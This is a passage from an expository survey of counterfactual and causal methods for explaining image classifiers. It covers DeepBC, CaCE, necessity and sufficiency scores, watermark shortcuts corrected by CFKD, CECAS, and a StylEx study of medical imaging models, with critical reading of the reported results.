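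On CelebA, Kladny and colleagues used a graph in which age and gender influence beards and baldness. When they requested a beard for the elderly woman, DeepBC made her male and kept her age the same. The face also became balder, because the learned equations make baldness more likely in old men. A comparison method that had no causal model and tried to change few attributes also made her male but left her hair as it was.

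They then compared the methods on 500 randomly generated cases. In the table, lower values are better, and both measures use squared distances.

| Method | Change in attributes | Change in noise |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| DeepBC | 0.611 | 0.498 |
| DeepBC with a wrong graph | 0.690 | 0.504 |
| Latent search without a causal model | 0.852 | 1.286 |

Kladny and colleagues treat a small change in noise as a sign that a counterfactual preserves the causal mechanisms. But DeepBC is designed to keep that change small, so its lead on this measure is unsurprising. The lead also almost disappears with absolute instead of squared distances, where DeepBC scores 0.310 and intervention 0.314. Scores also barely differ between the right graph and the wrong one.

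Ordinary counterfactual images are a special case of backtracking. If the only variables are the image and the classifier's output, DeepBC searches for the smallest latent change that gives the requested output. This is a sensible way to ask what input would have led to a different answer. But backtracking is a poor way to measure the effect of a beard, because DeepBC changed the gender along with the beard, and either could have caused a change in the score.

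### Average effects over many images

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect of a yes-or-no concept $C$ as

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)],$$

where $I$ is the image. In their model, the intervention leaves all other concepts at the values they already had, even if $C$ would normally influence them. CaCE is therefore an average direct effect. As with the score sensitivity of Denton and colleagues, opposite effects on different images cancel.

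A simpler measure would be $\mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C = 0]$, the difference in average score between images with and without the concept. This difference can be large even if the classifier ignores the concept. To test this, Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which a concept was more common in one class than in the other. The classifiers separated horizontal from vertical bars (the concept was colour), bathrooms from showers (a pasted object), and women from men (blond hair).

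"Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)" estimates CaCE with a conditional variational autoencoder, which takes the class and the concept as inputs. One estimate compares two generated images that share a random latent vector and differ only in the concept. The other compares a real image with a generated version in which the concept has changed.

| Images | How common the concept is in each class | Reference effect | Two generated images | Real and generated image | Simple difference |
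|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Faces | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Faces | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

The reference effect is exact for bars and rooms because the researchers could recolour the bar or remove the object themselves. When colour was only weakly correlated with direction, the classifier ignored colour, but the simple difference was still 0.21. When the correlation was very strong, the classifier relied on colour, but the simple difference overestimated how much. Comparing two generated images gave estimates close to the true effect.

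Comparing a real image with a generated one often gave an estimate of half the true effect or less. One possible reason is that redrawing the image also changes the classifier's score. On faces, the estimate almost perfectly matches the reference, but that reference is itself an estimate of the same kind, made with another generator, StarGAN, so the two may share errors.

Goyal and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no reference, which is to measure the effect of a concept that should have none. They added a random marker, unrelated to the label, to coloured digits and estimated its effect at 0.003. Failing this check would be a clear warning that other estimates may be wrong, though passing it does not prove them right.

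ImageCFGen's developers also score attributes by the average change in a classifier's output, but only for yes-or-no attributes and labels. Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, extend this scoring to attributes with many values. For each list of attributes, they average the classifier's scores over images generated from random latent vectors, then divide the result among the attributes with Shapley values, a standard way of sharing credit. They used only four images per list, so the averages may be noisy.

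### Necessity and sufficiency scores

An average effect does not distinguish an attribute that is needed for a label from one that is enough to produce it. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, measure the two separately. Let $a$ and $\hat{a}$ stand for the presence and absence of an attribute, and $y$ and $\hat{y}$ for the positive and negative label. The scores are

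$$\text{NEC} = P(\hat{y}_{A \leftarrow \hat{a}} \mid a, y), \qquad \text{SUF} = P(y_{A \leftarrow a} \mid \hat{a}, \hat{y}).$$

Necessity is the probability that removing the attribute would flip a positive label, among images that have both. Sufficiency is the probability that adding it would flip a negative label, among images that have neither the attribute nor a positive label. If removing heavy makeup flips the label of 10 out of 40 "attractive" faces that have it, the necessity of makeup is 0.25. If adding makeup flips the label of 30 out of 50 "unattractive" faces without it, its sufficiency is 0.6. Sufficiency can exceed necessity like this when cues are redundant, as in the X-rays where either of two segments was enough for the diagnosis.

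Alipour and colleagues computed these scores for an "attractive" classifier using 200 random faces from StyleGAN2. They trained a network that maps a latent vector and a list of requested attributes to a new latent vector. Its loss rewards the requested attributes, as recognised by a separate attribute classifier, and penalises distance from the original vector. Adding makeup or youth was most often sufficient to change a face's label from unattractive to attractive. Adding baldness or a moustache was most likely to remove the "attractive" label from a face that had it.

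As a check, they replaced the classifier with a logistic regression whose weights they knew, and the scores broadly matched the weights. But the regression took its inputs from the same attribute classifier that had guided the edits, so an edit that changed the attribute classifier's output without visibly changing the face could have passed the test.

The scores are also hard to interpret causally. Alipour and colleagues assume that the six attributes they study do not influence one another, but their edits often change several at once, and they acknowledge that the method does not separate the effects well. If adding makeup also makes a face look more feminine, the result is neither a direct effect, because gender has changed too, nor a total effect, because makeup does not cause a person's gender.

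## From what moves the classifier to what is true of the world

Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the labels of its training images. The feature may be a cause or an effect of what the label records, or it may merely appear in the same images. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label without being causally connected with it. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, recall a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise X-rays from an emergency-room machine, because pneumonia was more common among the patients there. The output claim is true in this case, since editing an image to look like an X-ray from that machine would raise the classifier's score, but the label claim is false because the machine does not cause pneumonia.

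### A smile classifier that relies on a watermark

Delzer and Bender planted a shortcut of this kind in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They put a watermark in the corner of every CelebA photograph and varied its opacity. In the training data, 98 per cent of the smiling people had a bold watermark and 98 per cent of the others had a faint one. The smile classifier correctly classified 94 per cent of validation photographs with the same correlation. When opacity was unrelated to smiling, its accuracy fell to 51 per cent. A classifier that used only the watermark would get 50 per cent, because it would be right only about smiling faces with bold watermarks and unsmiling faces with faint ones.

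Delzer and Bender show two counterfactual images that change the classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling". In one, which they call a true counterfactual, the mouth now smiles. In the other, which they call a false counterfactual, the mouth is the same but the watermark is bolder.

These names refer to the claim about the label. The false counterfactual reveals a mistake by the classifier, and it may well explain the classifier better than the other counterfactual does, since the accuracy figures suggest that the watermark decides most cases.

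Nor does a "true" counterfactual show that the mouth made the difference. Suppose that the log-odds of "smiling" are

$$-2 + 0.5\,M + 4\,W,$$

where the smile $M$ and the opacity $W$ run from 0 to 1. An edit of an unsmiling face with an invisible watermark adds a full smile and also raises the opacity to 0.4. The log-odds go from −2 to 0.1 and the label flips. Anyone who checks only whether the person is now smiling will call the counterfactual true, yet the smile supplied 0.5 of the rise and the watermark 1.6. By the working definition, the picture is ad hoc for "she smiled". Raising only the opacity, to 0.6, also flips the label, and that picture is false in Delzer and Bender's sense but causal for "the watermark became bolder".

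An edit that flips the label with invisible noise would also count as false, because the mouth stays the same. To avoid such edits, Delzer and Bender used SCE, a diffusion method that follows the gradients of a smoother copy of the classifier. A person still has to compare the two pictures to see which change "false" refers to.

### Retraining on false counterfactuals

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) corrects the classifier by retraining it on false counterfactuals, much as Bender and Morik did to check their edits. In Delzer and Bender's version, it works as follows:

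1. SCE makes four counterfactuals of every training and validation image.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, decides whether each one really belongs to the new class.
3. If it does not, it keeps the label of the original image and joins the dataset. The method discards the true counterfactuals.
4. The last layer of the classifier trains again on the enlarged dataset.

An unsmiling face with a bolder watermark therefore goes back into the training set as an example of "not smiling". Only eight of the original 800 training photographs showed such faces, so the additions weaken the link between watermark and label. The teacher does not need to know the shortcut in advance. The share of true counterfactuals, called feedback accuracy, also measures progress. If the teacher accepts 40 out of 100 counterfactuals before retraining and 80 out of 100 afterwards, the classifier has moved closer to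 the teacher's idea of the class.

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other correction methods. The table gives average accuracy over the four combinations of label and shortcut, so rare combinations count as much as common ones. The last column gives CFKD's accuracy on its worst combination.

| What the label records | Shortcut | Uncorrected | CFKD | Best other method | CFKD, worst combination |
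|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 51% | 95% | 80% | 88% |
| Smiling | Watermark | 51% | 80% | 69% | 51% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 73% | 79% | 75% | 52% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 55% | 79% | 81% | 46% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 73% | 84% | 83% | 67% |

The shortcut agreed with the label in 98 per cent of the training images for the first four tasks, and in about 82 per cent of the follicle images, which Delzer and Bender did not alter. They also ran the first four tasks with a shortcut linked to only one of the two classes. CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine datasets. It failed on the second version of the tissue task, where the average stayed at 75 per cent and the worst combination fell from 42 to 36 per cent.

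The improvement for smiling is some evidence that the false counterfactuals had altered the watermark, because adding pictures with unrelated changes would not have weakened the watermark's link with the label. But the correction was far from complete, since the classifier still did no better than chance on its worst combination.

Rare combinations had only two validation images each, which made it hard to choose good settings for the other methods. CFKD had the advantage of a teacher network trained on data without the shortcut. A hospital with such data could train its classifier on them directly, so CFKD's practical value depends on whether a human expert can do the teacher's job. Delzer and Bender ran one round of CFKD and trained only one classifier per dataset, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so the comparison is not fully independent.

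In the follicle task, the accepted criterion of maturity is the number of cell layers, and Delzer and Bender treat size as a shortcut. But maturing presumably makes a follicle larger, in which case size is an effect of maturity and the label claim is true of it. The teacher judges only whether the picture meets the definition of the class, not whether the attribute is causally connected to the class.

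### Steering edits away from shortcuts

CFKD looks for shortcuts in order to remove them. CECAS, the method of Qiao and colleagues, tries to keep them out of the explanation. It starts with an ordinary adversarial attack aimed at the target label, and passes the image through a diffusion model at each step to remove fine noise. It then adds the penalty on "spurious factors", which gives the objective

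$$\min_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x'),\, y'\big) + \beta\, L_S\big(g(s),\, g(s')\big).$$

$F$ is the diffusion model followed by the target classifier. The vectors $s$ and $s'$ are the supposedly spurious parts of the classifier's internal features for the original and the edited image, and $g$ is the auxiliary network that predicts the label from them. The weight $\beta$ sets how strictly the edit must preserve $g$'s prediction. CECAS then makes a second, sparser edit to find which pixels need to change, and restores the original everywhere else.

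For smiling on high-resolution CelebA faces, CECAS flipped 97.9 per cent of the labels, compared with 90.0 per cent for DiME and 77.5 per cent for ACE, two earlier diffusion methods. Its images were also the most realistic, with a Fréchet distance of 3.9, compared with 15.8 for DiME and 5.9 for ACE. CECAS had almost no advantage on the measure closest to its purpose, the number of other attributes changed by accident, which was 2.42 for CECAS, 2.52 for DiME and 2.76 for ACE. For age, it did worse than DiME on this measure, changing 5.33 other attributes compared with 4.00.

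The method's causal claim depends on how it decides which features are spurious. An autoencoder splits the classifier's features into two independent parts, and training maximises the influence of one part on the label and treats the other as spurious. In the watermark data, opacity predicts the label 98 per cent of the time, so the autoencoder would probably put it in the influential part, and CECAS would edit the watermark freely while presenting the result as causal. The assumptions are also hard to reconcile with the penalty. If the two parts are independent and only the first determines the label, the second carries no information about the label and $g$ has nothing to learn. The penalty can work only if the separation is imperfect or the assumption is false.

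Suppose the separation succeeds and CECAS protects the watermark. Even the broadest smile then leaves the toy classifier's log-odds at −1.5, so the label does not flip. That failure would be informative, but a weaker penalty would permit the earlier edit, with a full smile and a slightly bolder watermark. The viewer would then see a convincing smile, although the label flipped mainly because of the watermark in the corner.

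Qiao and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real danger. The flip rate fell steadily as they raised $\beta$, and they conclude that shortcuts had caused many of the flips at lower values. Someone who saw only the finished images would miss this fact about the classifier. (A strong penalty might also obstruct the search in ways unrelated to shortcuts, and protecting a random part of the features instead would test this.) Similarly, when ACE made women look older, it sometimes added dark patches to their chins. Qiao and colleagues attribute the patches to the correlation between beards and age in men, and CECAS avoids them. If the classifier does give a higher "old" score to a face with a dark chin, ACE's picture is the more accurate explanation, even though it is ugly.

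The vision-language model GPT-4o also graded the images, and CECAS scored highest on seven of eight datasets. The grading instructions asked in part whether the changed regions were causally relevant. A grader can judge from a picture whether a region ought to matter for smiling, but not whether it affected the classifier's output. To find shortcuts, an investigator would do better to run the search with and without the penalty and compare the flip rates and the pictures.

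### Eight medical classifiers

Anyone can say whether a watermark or a smile belongs to the label, but in medicine this may be an open question. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight tasks on three types of image. StylEx searches a generator's style coordinates for those that change a classifier's output. Some of the tasks, such as recognising cataracts, are routine for doctors, but doctors are not trained to tell from a retinal photograph whether a patient smokes.

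According to the 2023 preprint of the study, each generator had 5,952 style coordinates. Lang and colleagues dropped the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes, and shifted each of the others up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images. They kept a coordinate if it changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15 in at least roughly 10 per cent of the images in both classes or 20 per cent in one. They adjusted these percentages by hand for each classifier.

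A second filter, similar to one in the original StylEx search, dropped coordinates whose effect did not reverse when they were shifted in the opposite direction. These coordinates tended to produce images unlike any real ones, and the classifier's predictions on such images are unreliable.

This left 42 attributes. An expert in each field picked those that were clear, distinct and physiologically plausible, and 15 went to a panel of clinicians, engineers, epidemiologists and an expert in human–computer interaction. The clinicians first described what changed in the animated examples, and the panel then discussed why the change might help the classifier. The table lists all 15, with arrows showing their effect on the prediction.

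| Image and prediction | AUC | Passed the filters | Attributes the panel reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye: cataract | 87% | 4 | Cloudy spokes in the lens ↑; dimmer red reflection from the retina ↑ |
| Front of the eye: low haemoglobin | 79% | 5 | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye ↑; thicker eyeliner ↑ |
| Front of the eye: high blood sugar | 70% | 3 | Paler eyelid margin ↑; thicker pale ring around the cornea ↓ |
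| Retina: high blood pressure | 78% | 4 | Narrower arteries ↑ |
| Retina: smoker | 71% | 3 | Wider veins ↑ |
| Retina: male | 94% | 6 | More visible vessels behind the retina ↑ |
| Chest X-ray: abnormal | 97% | 8 | Larger left ventricle ↑; wider middle of the chest or more prominent aorta ↑; darker image ↑ |
| Chest X-ray: Black patient | 96% | 9 | More conspicuous bones ↑; larger upper lungs ↓; higher collarbones ↓ |

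The attributes relate to the labels in different ways. Cloudy spokes are a form of cataract, so they are part of what the label records. Wide retinal veins do not define smoking, but earlier medical research had linked the two. The panel also recognised narrow arteries as a sign of high blood pressure. In these cases the label claim is well supported by medical knowledge rather than by the edits.

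Eyeliner resembles the barometer in Woodward's example because it predicts lower haemoglobin without causing it. Women wear eyeliner more often than men and have lower haemoglobin on average. The study offers a partial check on this explanation, because the same classifier also predicted the patient's sex, and thicker eyeliner raised its prediction of "female" too.

The X-rays are probably darker because of how they were taken. Hospital staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed with portable machines, and the exposure of these images varies more. The panel suggested analysing bedside and standing X-rays separately, which would test this explanation directly. (The paper's abstract calls the darker images underexposed, but the results describe them as over-exposed.)

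The study did run follow-up tests of two other explanations. The pale ring around the cornea and high blood sugar both become more common with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the prediction of high blood sugar. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been unusually healthy. Plots of blood sugar and diabetic eye disease by age in the dataset supported this explanation.

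The other test concerned collarbones, which appear higher in bedside X-rays. The panel expected Black patients to have more of these X-rays because they are admitted to hospital more often, but the classifier associated high collarbones with other patients. Lang and colleagues found that 69 per cent of the images of Black patients were bedside X-rays, compared with 76 per cent for white patients. This fits the direction of the effect, and Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary with the same title as the study, present it as verification. The count confirms that the correlation exists in the data but does not show that the classifier uses it, and a gap of seven percentage points could explain only a small part of the classifier's performance, an AUC of 96 per cent.

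Some attributes remain unexplained. A paler eyelid margin might be a sign of disease of the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes, but the panel also mentions make-up, medication and irritants as possible causes. More visible vessels behind the retina raised the prediction of "male", the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. The experts could see other attributes changing but could not describe them.

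We cannot tell from the list how often medical classifiers rely on genuine signs, because an expert chose the attributes partly for their plausibility and 27 of the 42 were not reviewed in detail.

Lang and colleagues state that their method "was not designed to assess causality". They note that it does not meet the usual conditions for estimating causal effects from patient data, such as comparable groups, and that nobody established whether each supposed cause came before its effect. These objections apply to claims about patients and do not affect claims about what changes the classifier's output. Lang and Cole-Lewis describe the aim as generating hypotheses. The panel accordingly sorted its findings into known associations, associations in the literature that need more statistical work, new associations, and probable confounding or bias.

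### Testing the explanation on the object

Boge and Mosig consider an explanation scientific if it has consequences that an experiment could refute, and they don't accept an expert's approval as a substitute. They cite James Lind's eighteenth-century trial, which showed that lemons worked against scurvy. Nobody could explain why boiled juice failed, so doctors disputed the remedy for more than a century, until the discovery of vitamin C settled the matter.

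In theory, a counterfactual image can meet this standard. One would change the real object to match the altered picture and see whether its class changes. This is easy with eyeliner, because a patient can remove it, be photographed again and give another blood sample. If the prediction falls, the output claim has passed a test that doesn't involve a generator. If haemoglobin stays the same, that is evidence against eyeliner affecting it.

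Most medical attributes do not allow such a test. Boge and Mosig observe that nobody can produce a patient whose organs differ only in the way the picture shows, and that it is generally impossible to change a patient's age or a single genetic or metabolic factor.

The test also has a limitation that better technology would not remove, because diagnosis often works from effects to causes. Widening a vein in someone's retina would not make that person a smoker, even though wide veins may be a genuine sign of smoking. To test a sign of this kind, researchers have to change the suspected cause and observe the sign. For example, if high blood sugar makes the eyelid margin pale, treatment that lowers blood sugar might restore the colour.

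Boge and Mosig recommend an alternative that leaves the object as it is. The investigator turns the explanation into a hypothesis about the sample and tests it with a second kind of measurement on that sample. Suppose a classifier labels a tissue section as cancerous and a heatmap marks the regions that influenced it. A laboratory can test the hypothesis that these regions contain tumour by staining the section for known cancer genes, or by cutting the regions out and looking for mutations. Boge and Mosig found that pathology researchers had proposed explanations that could be tested this way but had not tested them systematically.

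An ophthalmologist could use the same approach for the pale eyelids, examining the oil glands of patients with pale and normal margins without knowing the classifier's predictions. If the glands were equally healthy in both groups, the proposed explanation would be wrong, although the classifier would still respond to the paleness.
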